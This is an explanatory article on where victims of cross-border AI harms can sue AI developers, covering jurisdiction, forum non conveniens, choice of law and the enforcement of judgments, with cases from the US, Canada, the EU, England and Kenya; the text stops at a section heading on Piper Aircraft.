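# Where victims of cross-border AI harms can sue, and whether courts will hear them

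## What a cross-border claim against an AI developer has to get through

A few companies, most of them in California, train the AI models that people in nearly every country use. When one of those models plays a part in an injury in Nairobi or Melbourne, the injured person and the company are under different legal systems. This raises the questions of which court can hear the case, which country's law applies, and how the injured person gets paid. The rules for answering these questions are called private international law, or conflict of laws. Each country has its own version, and courts developed much of it long before computers, in disputes over ships, trade and travelers.

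Svantesson, in *AI and Private International Law*, doubts that AI adds much to the field's existing problems. Lawyers have argued for years about where an internet libel happens, and they can argue the same way about a chatbot's mistake. The pattern of claims is more unusual than the rules, because possible claimants are everywhere while the possible defendants are a small group of developers, meaning companies that train a model and make it available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI.

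### Who gets hurt

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) defines cross-border AI harms as those whose effects, scale or chain of causes extend beyond one state's territory. These range from damage to one man's reputation to a war set off by an AI system, but the claims most likely to reach an ordinary court concern the smaller harms.

The simplest claim involves a user who is harmed by acting on a chatbot's answer, for instance by taking the wrong dose of a medicine. This user has usually accepted the developer's terms of service, which may include a forum clause that fixes where the parties must bring their disputes.

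In other cases the injured person never used the system and has no contract with the developer. Someone else used it, perhaps to plan an attack or run a fraud. The lawsuits against OpenAI over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are of this sort. People a chatbot spreads falsehoods about are in much the same position. Tran gives the example of a regional mayor in Australia whom ChatGPT falsely implicated in a foreign bribery scandal. He considered suing OpenAI for defamation, but the claim never went ahead.

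Harm can also come from a local product. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American firm, such as a version of Meta's Llama. If the chatbot gives patients bad health information, they can sue the local company in their own courts without bringing a cross-border claim. Whether they can also hold the American firm responsible is unsettled, which matters a lot if the local company is a start-up with no money to pay damages.

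### What the claimant has to prove

All these people would mostly rely on tort law, the part of civil law that makes those who wrongfully injure others compensate them. A claimant can try to show fault, meaning that the developer did not take reasonable care. She can also try to show that the product's design or warnings were defective, which in many countries makes the producer liable however careful it was. Either way, she has to prove causation (the fault or defect led to her injury) and damages (her losses, such as hospital bills, lost earnings and pain, expressed in money).

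Tort law aims mainly to compensate victims and to deter harm, since a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to spend money on preventing it. Tran argues that AI already strains both aims. It is hard to trace why a neural network gave a particular answer, and several firms may have contributed to the final product, so claimants struggle to prove a defect or identify which firm is responsible for it. Cross-border claims face a separate set of difficulties, and a claimant with an excellent case on fault and causation can still lose because of them.

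### Four questions

The first question is whether the court has personal jurisdiction over the developer, which Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Personal Jurisdiction* defines as a court's authority to make a binding decision about a particular person or business. Courts in the place where the developer is incorporated or has its headquarters have this authority automatically. Courts in the country where the injury happened or the victim lives need some link between the developer and that country. Without one, the court either dismisses the claim or issues a judgment that courts elsewhere will ignore.

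Even a court with power over the defendant may dismiss a claim under the doctrine of forum non conveniens if the judge finds that a court in another country is better placed to hear it. Most versions of the doctrine require an adequate alternative forum, meaning another court that can take the case and offer some real remedy. Many claims end after such a dismissal, even though it does not decide who was right. When a US court dismissed the claims of victims of the 1984 Bhopal gas leak, they had to start again in India.

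The court then applies choice-of-law rules to decide which country's law governs the claim. This step is less of a barrier than the others and mainly affects the claim's strength and value. The governing law determines whether the claimant must prove fault, how long she had to sue, and how much compensation she can receive for her injury. If courts applying that law award very little, she can win and the award may still not cover the cost of suing.

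Last, she has to collect the money, because a judgment does not compensate her until it is paid. If the developer does not pay voluntarily and its money is in another country, she needs that country's courts to recognize the judgment, which means accepting it as binding, and then enforce it, which means using their powers to take the money. The Federal Judicial Center's *Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments*, a guide for American judges, describes this stage as usually the final goal of litigation.

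An example with invented figures shows how the questions compound. Suppose an injury is worth $1 million under California law, but the case is governed by the law of a country where courts award a tenth as much. If the claimant has a 70 percent chance of getting past each of the other three questions, her claim is worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × $100,000, or about $34,000, before accounting for legal fees and the risk that she can't prove fault. Few lawyers would sue a large AI company for that amount.

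### Suing in Nairobi

Njeri, an invented claimant, lives in Nairobi. She asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together, the chatbot tells her it is safe, and her kidneys fail. The developer is in San Francisco and has no office, staff or bank account in Kenya. When she opened her account, she accepted terms that send all disputes to California courts.

Her own courts are the obvious place to start because her doctors and records are in Nairobi, she can find a lawyer there, and she does not need a visa to give evidence. But the developer is abroad, so she has to ask the Kenyan court for leave to serve the papers there, and the developer will probably reply that the court has no jurisdiction over it.

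Three lawsuits against Meta, the owner of Facebook, suggest how such a claim might proceed. In one of them, Daniel Motaung, a former content moderator for a Meta contractor in Nairobi, sued in May 2022. In January 2024, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, he got the court's permission to serve Meta in the United States and Ireland. Meta's appeal on jurisdiction failed that September. In March 2026, almost four years after Motaung sued, Nothias wrote that the case could now go to trial.

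The rulings favor claimants. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), Kenya's Court of Appeal held that whether Meta does "virtual business" in Kenya is a question of fact, to be settled at a full hearing and not on a preliminary motion. In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), a case in Kenya's High Court about violent and hateful posts on Facebook, Meta pointed to the clause in its terms that sends disputes to American courts, but the judge refused to strike the case out. These rulings give Njeri only limited support, because they concern employment and constitutional rights, not tort. Meta also had moderators working for it in Nairobi through contractors, while Njeri's developer has only users in Kenya.

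If she wins anyway, she has to take her judgment to California. Under section 1716 of California's Code of Civil Procedure (2023), a court must recognize a foreign money judgment unless a listed exception applies, and the developer has to prove that one does. At least two of the exceptions are a serious risk for her.

One is jurisdiction, which the developer can now dispute a second time. Under California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1717*, the Kenyan court must have had power over the developer under both Kenyan law and California's own standards. The developer loses the objection based on California's standards if, for example, it agreed in advance to Kenyan jurisdiction, the claim arose from the business of an office it had in Kenya, or it appeared voluntarily in the Kenyan case, unless it appeared only to contest jurisdiction or to protect property from seizure. So a developer with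 no Kenyan office has good reason either to appear in Nairobi solely to object, or to stay away, let Njeri win by default, and fight in California. The Court of Appeal's approach makes appearing solely to object riskier, because if a Kenyan judge leaves jurisdiction to the full trial, the developer may have to take part in that trial to press its objection, and section 1717 does not specify whether this still counts as appearing only to object.

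The other danger is the forum clause. California courts must refuse to recognize a foreign judgment if the case went ahead in breach of an agreement to settle the dispute elsewhere, unless the claimant shows a good reason that outweighs the breach. A Kenyan judge's decision to hear Njeri's case despite the clause would not bind a judge in San Francisco. Third-party victims have an advantage here because they never agreed to a forum clause.

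Foreign defamation judgments are even harder to enforce in the United States. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments* explains that the SPEECH Act, a 2010 federal statute, bars American courts from enforcing them unless the defendant would also have been liable under the free-speech standards of the US Constitution. The Australian mayor would have faced this obstacle if he had sued at home and won.

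### Suing in San Francisco

Njeri could instead sue in California, where the developer is based. Nobody will dispute that a California court has power over a San Francisco company, and if she wins there she can collect without asking a foreign court to enforce the judgment. She would need an American lawyer and would have to run the case from the other side of the world. Her main worry is that the judge will decline to hear the case on the ground that it belongs in her home country's courts.

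Federal courts apply a three-step test, set out in Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Forum Non Conveniens*. (State courts have their own versions, many of them similar.) The judge first asks whether another court is available and adequate, then how much weight the claimant's choice of court deserves, then whether convenience and the public interest outweigh that choice. Defendants rarely fail the first step. A foreign court is available if it has jurisdiction over the defendant and the time limit for suing has not expired, and defendants regularly promise to waive both objections. It is adequate if it offers some remedy, even a much smaller one. At the second step, Njeri's choice counts for less than a Californian's would, because the Supreme Court presumes that a claimant who lives abroad did not choose an American court for its convenience.

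The outcome of the third step is less certain. Njeri's doctors and hospital records are in Nairobi. The records of how the developer trained and tested the model, and the engineers who could explain them, are probably in San Francisco. A case mainly about her injury therefore favors Kenya, while one mainly about the model's design favors California. Unlike a third-party victim, Njeri also has a forum clause. It hurts her case in Nairobi but may help her in California, because a developer whose own terms name California's courts will find it awkward to call them inconvenient.

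If the judge does dismiss the case, Njeri would have to sue in Nairobi after losing some years, but the dismissal may have fixed the weakest point of her first route. If the developer promised to accept Kenyan jurisdiction as a condition of dismissal, it has agreed in advance to the Kenyan court's power over it. Under section 1717, that agreement prevents it from objecting that the Kenyan court lacked jurisdiction under California's standards.

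It may also have left her with nothing. When Texaco was sued in the United States over oil pollution in Ecuador, it got the case dismissed by arguing that Ecuador's courts were adequate. Letters Blogatory's *The Access To Justice Gap In Transnational Litigation* (2011) recalls that after the Ecuadorian claimants won a huge judgment there, Texaco and its successor Chevron returned to the American courts to argue that nobody should enforce it.

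Whytock and Robertson (2011), in *Forum Non Conveniens and the Enforcement of Foreign Judgments*, show that a defendant can, without contradicting itself, defend a foreign court system to get an American case dismissed and then attack that system to avoid enforcement of its judgment. The test for dismissal is lenient and concerns whether the claimant will have some remedy abroad, while the test for enforcement is stricter and concerns whether the defendant got a fair hearing. A country's courts can pass the first test and fail the second, leaving the claimant with neither an American trial nor a foreign judgment she can use. In a later comment, Whytock proposes that judges apply the stricter test at both stages, and that a defendant who has vouched for a foreign court system be barred from attacking it afterwards unless it has changed in ways nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

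It is unclear how often claimants fall into this gap. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's primer on foreign judgments, American courts have refused only a few foreign judgments because a country's whole legal system was unfair. Someone like Njeri is more likely to run out of money or the will to go on while moving from one court to the other.

A victim can more easily bring her claim in her own country's courts, but their judgment is harder to collect. Collection is easier if she sues in the developer's home country, provided she can persuade the judge there to keep the case. Svantesson sees the same imbalance across the online world, where states readily claim jurisdiction over foreign companies but are much slower to enforce one another's judgments.

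### Court, law and money from different countries

A California court may apply another country's law to a case, including to the damages. Courts usually apply the choice-of-law rules of the place where they sit, and those rules can select foreign law. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Choice of Law* explains that an American judge first compares the laws of the places connected with the dispute. The judge has to choose between them only if they conflict, and looks first for a statute that settles the matter. Njeri was injured in Kenya, so the judge might well pick Kenyan law. The case would then follow California procedure, but Kenyan law would decide whether the developer is liable and how much it owes her for the injury to her kidneys.

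A claimant may be able to collect in a third country. If the developer keeps funds in an Irish subsidiary, for example, a claimant with a Kenyan or California judgment might try to collect in Ireland. Irish courts would apply their own rules on whether to recognize the judgment and whether the parent's creditors can reach a subsidiary's assets.

AI makes it harder to tell which countries a claim is connected to. Svantesson imagines an Italian company that develops an AI tool on cloud servers in the United States and Singapore, with staff in India and Nigeria, and asks where the training took place. He thinks there is no single answer, though a lawyer might expect one. A claim over a badly trained model could have plausible links to all five countries, and to the country where someone was hurt.

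The four questions also affect one another. One of the public-interest factors in forum non conveniens is whether the judge would have to interpret and apply foreign law. If Njeri's lawyers concede that Kenyan law governs her claim, they give the developer another argument for sending the case to Nairobi. Insisting on California law instead may force them to argue the third question before they have won the second.

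## Which courts have power over a foreign AI developer

### At home and elsewhere

American law divides personal jurisdiction into two kinds. A court with general jurisdiction over a company can hear any claim against it, wherever the events took place, but only courts where the company is at home have this power. Courts elsewhere can have specific jurisdiction, which covers only claims connected with the company's dealings in their territory. Most other legal systems make a similar division.

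In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a company is normally "at home", and so subject to general jurisdiction, only where it is incorporated and where it has its principal place of business, however much it sells elsewhere. Twenty-two residents of Argentina had sued the German carmaker in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary helped the military dictatorship kidnap, torture and kill workers. They had argued that California courts had jurisdiction because Daimler's American distributor had offices in the state and sold many cars there.

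This rule helps foreign victims of the big American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies with headquarters in San Francisco, so a person hurt in Manila can sue either one in California without showing any link between the injury and the state. But someone in Manila hurt by a Chinese developer's model can't choose California as a neutral place to sue just because the developer has American customers.

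The leading case on specific jurisdiction is *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), about two car crashes, one in Montana and one in Minnesota. Ford did business in both states, but it had first sold these two cars elsewhere and later owners had brought them in. Ford therefore argued that nothing it had done in Montana or Minnesota caused the crashes. The Supreme Court let both cases go ahead. Under its test, a company must have deliberately sought business in the state, and the claim must arise out of that business or relate to it. Ford met this test because it had advertised, sold and repaired the same models in both states for years, and the plaintiffs did not have to prove that this activity led to the crashes.

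A developer that advertises a chatbot in a state and charges thousands of people there to use it looks a lot like Ford. But the Court said in a footnote that it was not considering internet transactions, which might raise different questions. The federal appeals court for the western states took up one such question in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) and held that a Californian could sue a Canadian payments company in California for allegedly putting tracking software on his phone, even though the company treated California no differently from anywhere else.

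These tests also matter to people who sue outside the United States. If Njeri asks a San Francisco court to enforce a Kenyan judgment, the judge will ask whether the Kenyan court's power over the developer met California's standards. California gives its courts as much power as the US Constitution permits. Her lawyers could cite *Ford* to argue that the developer served a Kenyan market with the product that damaged her kidneys.

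### Toronto Star v. OpenAI

The most useful ruling so far on a foreign court's power over an AI developer comes from Ontario. In November 2024 a group of Canadian news organizations, including the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail, Postmedia and CBC/Radio-Canada, sued OpenAI and related companies there. They alleged that OpenAI had copied articles from their websites to train its models, and that in doing so it had infringed their copyright, got around technical protections, broken the websites' terms of use and unjustly enriched itself. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case or leave it to American judges. According to The Canadian Press' *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* (2025), the company argued that it was not located in Ontario, did no business there, and had done its crawling and training elsewhere.

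Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court ruled on November 7, 2025. She applied a two-step test from *Club Resorts v. Van Breda*, a 2012 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada, which Wolanski and Taillieu, in *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use*, set out. The claimant first needs a "good arguable case" that at least one of five connections exists:

- the defendant is domiciled or resident in the province;
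- it carries on business there;
- it committed the tort there;
- a contract connected with the dispute was made there;
- property related to the claims is there.

The defendant can then try to show that the connection is too weak to reflect a real relationship between the dispute and the province.

The judge found the second, third and fourth connections. *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025), by the publishers' law firm, Lenczner Slaght, lists the activities that persuaded her. Several OpenAI companies collected data from Canadian websites with web crawlers, used that data and Ontario users' prompts to develop their models, advertised to Ontario customers and signed contracts with them. They did all of this online. The contract connection came from the publishers' terms of use, which OpenAI had arguably accepted by visiting their sites.

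On the tort, extracts from the ruling quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright year in review 2025 2026* (2026) show that OpenAI conceded that computers in Canada had hosted a small minority of the websites. It argued that this was irrelevant because scraping and training take place where a request for data arrives and where the response goes out. The judge relied instead on an older Supreme Court case about music on the internet, which treats Canada as sufficiently connected to a transmission if it is sent from or received in Canada.

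She examined each company separately. Cottier and McCann's *Ontario Court Confirms Jurisdiction in OpenAI Copyright Dispute* names the six that stayed in the case: OpenAI Inc., OAI Corporation, OpenAI LLC, OpenAI Global LLC, OpenAI Holdings LLC and OpenAI OpCo LLC. She let out OpenAI GP LLC and three entities belonging to OpenAI's start-up fund, because the publishers had not established that any of them took part in the alleged copying.

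OpenAI's fallback argument was that the Ontario court should decline the case under forum non conveniens. In Ontario, the defendant must prove that the other court is clearly more appropriate, and OpenAI did not. The claims rested on Canadian law, and there was no evidence that an Ontario judgment would be unenforceable. There was no parallel case in the United States, and the possibility that someone might bring one was not decisive. The judge also thought that a fair and efficient legal system should let Canadian authors pursue foreign companies in Canada over works created there.

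The point about enforcement offers limited reassurance. The publishers benefited from a gap in the evidence because OpenAI had the burden of proof, and nobody has yet tested whether a California court would accept the eventual judgment.

Under the same ruling, a developer can contest jurisdiction in Ontario quite fully without giving up its objection. The publishers argued that OpenAI had submitted to the Ontario court by asking it to decide whether it could hear this type of claim. The judge disagreed, because submission takes a deliberate, voluntary act and OpenAI had objected from the start.

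On November 13, 2026, the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal in a copyright lawsuit brought by news publishers (The Canadian Press, *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead*, 2026). A month earlier, a coalition that includes Canada's largest newspapers had sued Anthropic in Ontario as well (The Canadian Press, *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario*, 2026).

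Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian technology lawyer, objects that the 2025 ruling found OpenAI to be carrying on business in Ontario based on purely virtual activities, without mentioning two Supreme Court of Canada decisions that he reads as requiring a physical presence. He also thinks the judge skipped ordinary contract rules by not asking whether OpenAI knew of the newspapers' terms or how an automated crawler could accept them. OpenAI now has to defend the case in Ontario, but the Supreme Court has not settled when an online business counts as present in a province.

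Justice Kimmel also did not decide whether Canadian copyright law covers copying done abroad, which she left for later. Eleven days after the appeal ruling, a different court struck out four authors' claim against Meta because the copying and training had happened in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026).

### From copied articles to injured people

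*Toronto Star* is a copyright and contract case with no physical injury. Its finding about carrying on business applies most easily to injury claims, because a developer that advertises to Ontarians, signs them up and uses their prompts is carrying on business in Ontario whether the claim is about a newspaper article or an injury. The contract connection applies poorly, since a third-party victim has no contract with the developer and a user's contract may require her to sue elsewhere.

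An injured person can probably make a better argument about where the tort happened than the newspapers could. In *Moran v. Pyle* (1973), an electrician in Saskatchewan had died while changing a light bulb, and his family blamed the Ontario manufacturer, which had no business or property in Saskatchewan. The Supreme Court of Canada still let the family sue there, because a company that carelessly makes a dangerous product commits the tort where the product causes harm, if it should have foreseen the product's use there. A developer that offers its chatbot in Ontario would struggle to argue that it could not foresee use in Ontario. It might object that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, but it is hard to see why that should affect where someone got hurt.

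But the injury has to happen in the province. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Judgment on appeal* (2025) summarizes *Sinclair v. Venezia Turismo*, in which a Canadian traveler hurt abroad could not sue the foreign companies in Ontario.

Developers will also cite *Shirodkar v. Coinbase*, a 2025 decision of the Ontario Court of Appeal. An Ontario investor sued the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase under Ontario securities law, but the only real link to the province was that he had used the platform from a computer there. McCarthy Tétrault's *Accessing a Global Internet Platform from Ontario is not Enough* (2025) quotes the court as calling such access "at best, a weak presumptive connecting factor". If such access were enough, courts in every country where Coinbase had even one customer would have jurisdiction over it.

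The two cases can be reconciled on their facts. Mr. Shirodkar logged in from Ontario to trade with foreign companies, and everything he complained about happened in those trades. OpenAI, according to the judge, took material from Canadian sites and sold products to Canadians. Someone who gets dangerous medical advice in Toronto and falls ill there can point to the harm itself as a link to Ontario, so she needs to rely much less on where she was when she logged in.

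In British Columbia, where the Tumbler Ridge shooting took place, a statute sets the test for jurisdiction, which also requires a real and substantial connection. Blakes' *Connections Matter* (2026) describes two recent appeal rulings there. In *Clearview AI*, which involved a facial recognition company, the court held that provincial privacy law applies to foreign businesses that operate online. In *Airbnb v. Ware*, it held that jurisdiction cannot be based only on a foreign company's relationship to other defendants or on its side activities.

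### The European Union

Under the general rule in Article 4 of Brussels I Recast, a regulation shared by EU countries, anyone can sue a defendant in the EU country where that defendant is domiciled. A company is domiciled where it has its registered seat, central administration or principal place of business. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary can therefore be sued in Ireland over an injury that happened anywhere, much as its parent can be in California.

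Article 7(2) also lets tort claimants sue in the courts of "the place where the harmful event occurred or may occur". In *Bier v. Mines de Potasse d'Alsace* (1976), a Dutch plant nursery complained that a French mine was dumping salt into the Rhine. The EU's Court of Justice held that the phrase covers both the place where the defendant acted and the place where the damage happened, and that the claimant can choose between them. So a German patient can sue the Irish subsidiary in Germany if a chatbot's advice injures him there.

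Article 7(2) applies only to defendants domiciled in the EU, so he cannot use it against the American parent. Article 8(1), on co-defendants, lets a claimant bring closely connected claims against several EU companies in the home court of any one of them, which helps if an Irish subsidiary and a French reseller both played a part. But it is also limited to defendants domiciled in the EU, so he cannot use it to add a company in San Francisco.

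Under Article 6, jurisdiction over most defendants outside the EU depends on the national rules of the country where the claimant sues. Some of these rules resemble Article 7(2), and others go much further. France allows its citizens to sue foreigners in French courts based on the claimant's nationality alone, and Article 6 extends that privilege to anyone domiciled in France. German courts can hear a claim against a foreign company that owns assets in Germany if the dispute is sufficiently connected to the country. A claimant may win under such a rule, but a French judgment that rests only on the claimant's nationality would probably fail California's jurisdiction test. The judgment is more useful if the developer has money in Europe.

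Consumers can sue at home more easily. Under Articles 17 and 18 of the Brussels I Recast Regulation, a person who uses a service for private purposes can sue the other party to the contract in their own country, wherever that party is based, if it directed its business there. The Court of Justice has said that a website being accessible in a country doesn't show this, but a price in euros, local advertising and support in the local language can. In *Reliantco* (2020), it extended the consumer rules to a tort claim that the claimant could not separate from the contract. A Spanish user who follows a chatbot's advice and gets ill can therefore probably sue its provider in Spain, even if the provider is American. If someone else uses the chatbot to help injure a Spanish pedestrian, the pedestrian has no consumer contract with the provider and has to use the tort rules.

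Those rules are hard to apply to AI systems. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco trains a model, a manager in Dublin approves its release in Europe, a data center in Finland generates the answer, and the user reads it in Lisbon. Each of these could be the act that caused the harm. In *Wintersteiger* (2012), a case about an online trademark, the Court of Justice rejected the server's location as too uncertain and chose the place where the advertiser was established. By that reasoning, the relevant act for an AI system might be the decision to train or release it. For most large models, that decision was made in the United States, so it gives no EU court jurisdiction, and the claimant has to rely on the place of damage.

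The place where the damage happened is usually obvious for a bodily injury, but harder to identify for lost money or reputation. In cases about investment losses, the Court of Justice has been reluctant to accept that the damage happened wherever the claimant keeps his bank account, because a defendant could rarely predict where that would be. For falsehoods published online, *eDate Advertising* (2011) lets the victim claim for all her damage where the publisher is established or where she has the center of her interests. In every other country, she can claim only for the damage done there. A Polish surgeon could therefore sue an Irish subsidiary in Poland if its chatbot told people across Europe that she had lost her license. But *eDate* concerned web pages that anyone could open, whereas a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, so she would have to find out who received the false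 answers and where.

### England and Kenya

England left the Brussels system at the end of 2020. A claimant now normally needs permission to serve papers on a defendant abroad. She has to show a serious issue to be tried, a good arguable case that her claim fits one of a list of "gateways", and that England is the proper place for the case. Her claim fits the tort gateway if she suffered damage in England or the damage resulted from an act there. Another gateway lets her add a foreign company that is a necessary or proper party to a claim against someone she has already sued.

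English judges interpret "damage" broadly. In *FS Cairo (Nile Plaza) v. Brownlie* (2021), the UK Supreme Court allowed an Englishwoman hurt in a car crash in Egypt to sue an Egyptian hotel company in England because she continued to suffer the effects at home. That rule would have helped the Canadian traveler in *Sinclair*. Claimants can also use the gateways against American technology companies. In *Vidal-Hall v. Google* (2015), the Court of Appeal upheld permission for three people in England to serve a claim on Google in the United States. They alleged that Google had tracked their browsing by bypassing the privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser.

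The Kenyan litigation against Meta goes further, since some of the harm happened in neither Kenya nor the United States. Abrham Meareg, the lead claimant in *Meareg*, says Facebook posts incited the killing of his father in Ethiopia in 2021. The case was linked to Kenya because moderators in Nairobi handled Ethiopian content for Meta. Kenya's High Court accepted in April 2025 that it could hear the case, but it has not decided whether Meta is liable.

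AI developers can have similar links. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used workers in Nairobi, employed by the contractor Sama, to label violent and abusive text for its safety filters. An Ethiopian harmed by a chatbot might try to sue in Kenya on that basis. She would need to connect the labeling to her injury, whereas Mr. Meareg's case is directly about how Meta moderated the posts.

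### Which company to sue

A developer is usually a group of companies, and a court needs jurisdiction over each one that the claimant sues. The American companies typically train the models and hold most of the money. In most of Europe, OpenAI and Google users contract with an Irish subsidiary. A local company elsewhere may only sell subscriptions or employ staff.

The local company is the easiest to sue, but a claim against it is often the least useful. In *Shirodkar*, the Ontario court had jurisdiction over Coinbase Canada, but that company had no involvement in the investor's trades. The court put the claim against it on hold in favor of the Irish courts and dismissed the claims against the foreign companies. The investor argued that the companies were so interrelated that jurisdiction over one should cover them all, but according to McCarthy Tétrault, the judges would have needed evidence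 that a "single controlling mind" directed the acts in question.

A parent company can't always use this separation to protect itself. National Law Review's *No Office, No Problem* (2026) cites *Munchkin v. Angelcare* (2024), in which Canada's Federal Court of Appeal refused to excuse an American parent from patent infringement merely because it had no office or employees in Canada. Because the parent's own conduct is what counts, the best target for an AI injury is the company that trained the model or decided to release it, with the company that supplied the service as a second defendant. An outsider may not know which company did what, so there is good reason to name several at the start, as the Canadian publishers did.

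### Forum and arbitration clauses

A user's contract can override much of this. Besides a forum clause, it may include an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator, usually with no jury and often with no right to join other users in a class action. American courts readily enforce both. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the Supreme Court enforced a clause printed on a cruise ticket that required a couple from Washington State to sue in Florida.

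European consumers have much stronger protection. Under Article 19 of Brussels I Recast, a forum clause generally cannot take away a consumer's right to sue at home unless the consumer agreed to it after the dispute arose. The regulation does not cover arbitration, but the EU's directive on unfair contract terms lists mandatory arbitration clauses among the terms a court may treat as unfair.

Canadian law varies by province and depends more on the judge. In *Douez v. Facebook* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce a clause requiring a British Columbia user to sue Facebook in California, citing unequal bargaining power and the importance of privacy rights. In *Uber v. Heller* (2020), it struck down a clause that required an Ontario driver to arbitrate in the Netherlands and pay about $14,500 in upfront fees. Quebec goes further and bars companies from using such clauses against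 consumers. These cases did not help the investor in *Shirodkar*, because he had no evidence that suing in Ireland would be unconscionable.

Even in the United States, a clause dictating where users can sue binds only those who agreed to it. Austin Skaggs, a Californian, sued xAI in May 2026, alleging that it shared private queries to its chatbot Grok with third parties. xAI asked the federal court in San Jose to move the case to Texas, as its terms required. Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused the request on August 13 in *Skaggs v. X.AI*.

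The ruling depended on two screens, which the trade site PPC Land describes. The sign-up page had four buttons for creating an account, then a line for people who already had one, then empty space. At the very bottom, a gray sentence said that by continuing the user agreed to xAI's terms, and the link to the terms was white. The judge remarked that "the difference between light gray and white is a matter of degree". On the chat page the notice was again at the bottom, far from the box where users type, and the links were not underlined. The judge accepted that someone who opens an account and keeps using it should expect some terms to apply. But she found that Mr. Skaggs had not received reasonably conspicuous notice of these terms, so he had not agreed to them.

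The ruling comes from one trial judge and depends on how the page was designed. xAI cited five earlier decisions that had enforced its own or related companies' clauses, but the judge distinguished all five, two of them because the claimants had admitted seeing the terms. A developer can avoid the problem by making users tick a box to accept its terms.

The same argument could remove one obstacle to Njeri's collecting a Kenyan judgment in California. If she never agreed to the forum clause, she did not breach it by suing in Nairobi. But the clause may help her if she sues in California instead, so she would have to choose her position carefully.

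*Skaggs* also contrasts with *Toronto Star*, because a Californian judge found that a person who had used Grok for months had not accepted its terms, while an Ontario judge found it arguable that OpenAI's crawlers had accepted the newspapers' terms. The Ontario publishers had to meet only the low standard for an early motion, and OpenAI is a sophisticated company that has its own website terms. Even so, the contract finding looks like the weaker part of the Ontario ruling.

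### People who never signed up

Third-party victims are usually not bound by these forum clauses because a contract binds only those who make it. But a person who sues on the basis of the contract may have to accept its forum clause too, and if a user has died, some of the family's claims may belong to the user's estate, which is bound as the user was.

A less obvious risk is that the victim has an account with the developer, whose terms may require arbitration. In 2024 a widower sued Disney over his wife's death from an allergic reaction after a meal at a restaurant in a Disney complex in Florida. Disney argued that he had to arbitrate because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It dropped the argument after a public outcry, so no court ruled on it. More than a billion people use AI, so many of those hurt by someone else's use of a chatbot will have accepted the same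 developer's terms for unrelated reasons. Whether a clause covering "any dispute" applies to such injuries will depend on its wording and on how much a judge thinks a person agrees to by using a chatbot for everyday tasks.

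## Forum non conveniens: how a court sends a case abroad

A developer sued in its American home court can't contest jurisdiction, so its main way to avoid a foreigner's lawsuit there is a motion to dismiss for forum non conveniens. It files the motion early, before anyone has proved anything about its model.

### The federal test, step by step

Federal judges take the test from two U.S. Supreme Court decisions: *Gulf Oil Corp. v. Gilbert* (1947), about a warehouse fire in Virginia, and *Piper Aircraft Co. v. Reyno* (1981), about a plane crash in Scotland. The defendant has the burden of proof.

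A court must first identify an available and adequate alternative forum. The US Supreme Court said in *Piper* that a forum is inadequate only in rare circumstances, for instance if its courts don't allow litigation of the subject. It cited a 1978 case in which a federal judge in Delaware refused to send a claim against Texaco to Ecuador because it was unclear whether any tribunal there would hear it. Delay can also make a forum inadequate, but only if it is extreme. In *Bhatnagar v. Surrendra Overseas* (1995), a federal appeals court kept a case that might have taken up to 25 years in India. The four years that Daniel Motaung spent in Kenya on preliminary arguments with Meta would be far too short to make a forum inadequate.

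The judge then decides how much weight to give the claimant's choice of court, and gives it less if she is foreign. In *Iragorri v. United Technologies* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York told judges to use a sliding scale, giving the choice more weight if the claimant had practical reasons for it and less if she mainly wanted a generous jury. A foreign claimant therefore has good reason to explain at the start which engineers and records she needs from San Francisco.

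Finally, the judge weighs a list of factors from *Gilbert*. The private factors concern the convenience of the parties, and the public ones concern the court and the community around it. For Njeri, the invented Kenyan whose kidneys failed after she followed a chatbot's advice, they might look like this:

| Factor | For trial in Kenya | For trial in California |
|---|---|---|
| Private: documents | Hospital and pharmacy records | Training data, safety tests, internal messages |
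| Private: witnesses | Her doctors, family and employer | The engineers, and the managers who approved the release |
| Private: power to compel witnesses | A pharmacist who won't travel | Former employees of the developer |
| Private: other defendants | The pharmacy or hospital | American suppliers of the service |
| Public: local interest | The safety of Kenyan patients | The conduct of a Californian company |
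| Public: governing law | Kenyan law may well apply | Kenyan statutes and judgments are in English |
| Public: burden on jurors | Californians have no link to the injury | The company is their neighbor |

The power to compel witnesses often matters most. A judge in San Francisco can't order a pharmacist in Nairobi to testify. If the developer's defense is that the pharmacist ignored an obvious danger, it will want him in the same trial, both as a witness and as someone who might have to pay damages. The developer doesn't have to list every witness it would call. In *Piper*, the Court accepted general descriptions because the manufacturers were arguing that they couldn't reach the witnesses to interview them.

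The evidence in California is easier to move. Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code lets a federal judge order a local company to hand over documents for use in a foreign trial. That helps Njeri if her case ends up in Nairobi, but it weakens her argument that the case has to stay in California because the records are there.

An appeals court can reverse the decision only for a clear abuse of discretion, so it is not supposed to redo the weighing. A claimant can appeal a dismissal immediately but must meet that standard. A developer that loses the motion in federal court usually can't appeal until the case is over. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which judge gets the case, and a developer that loses the motion has a strong reason to settle.

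### *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno*

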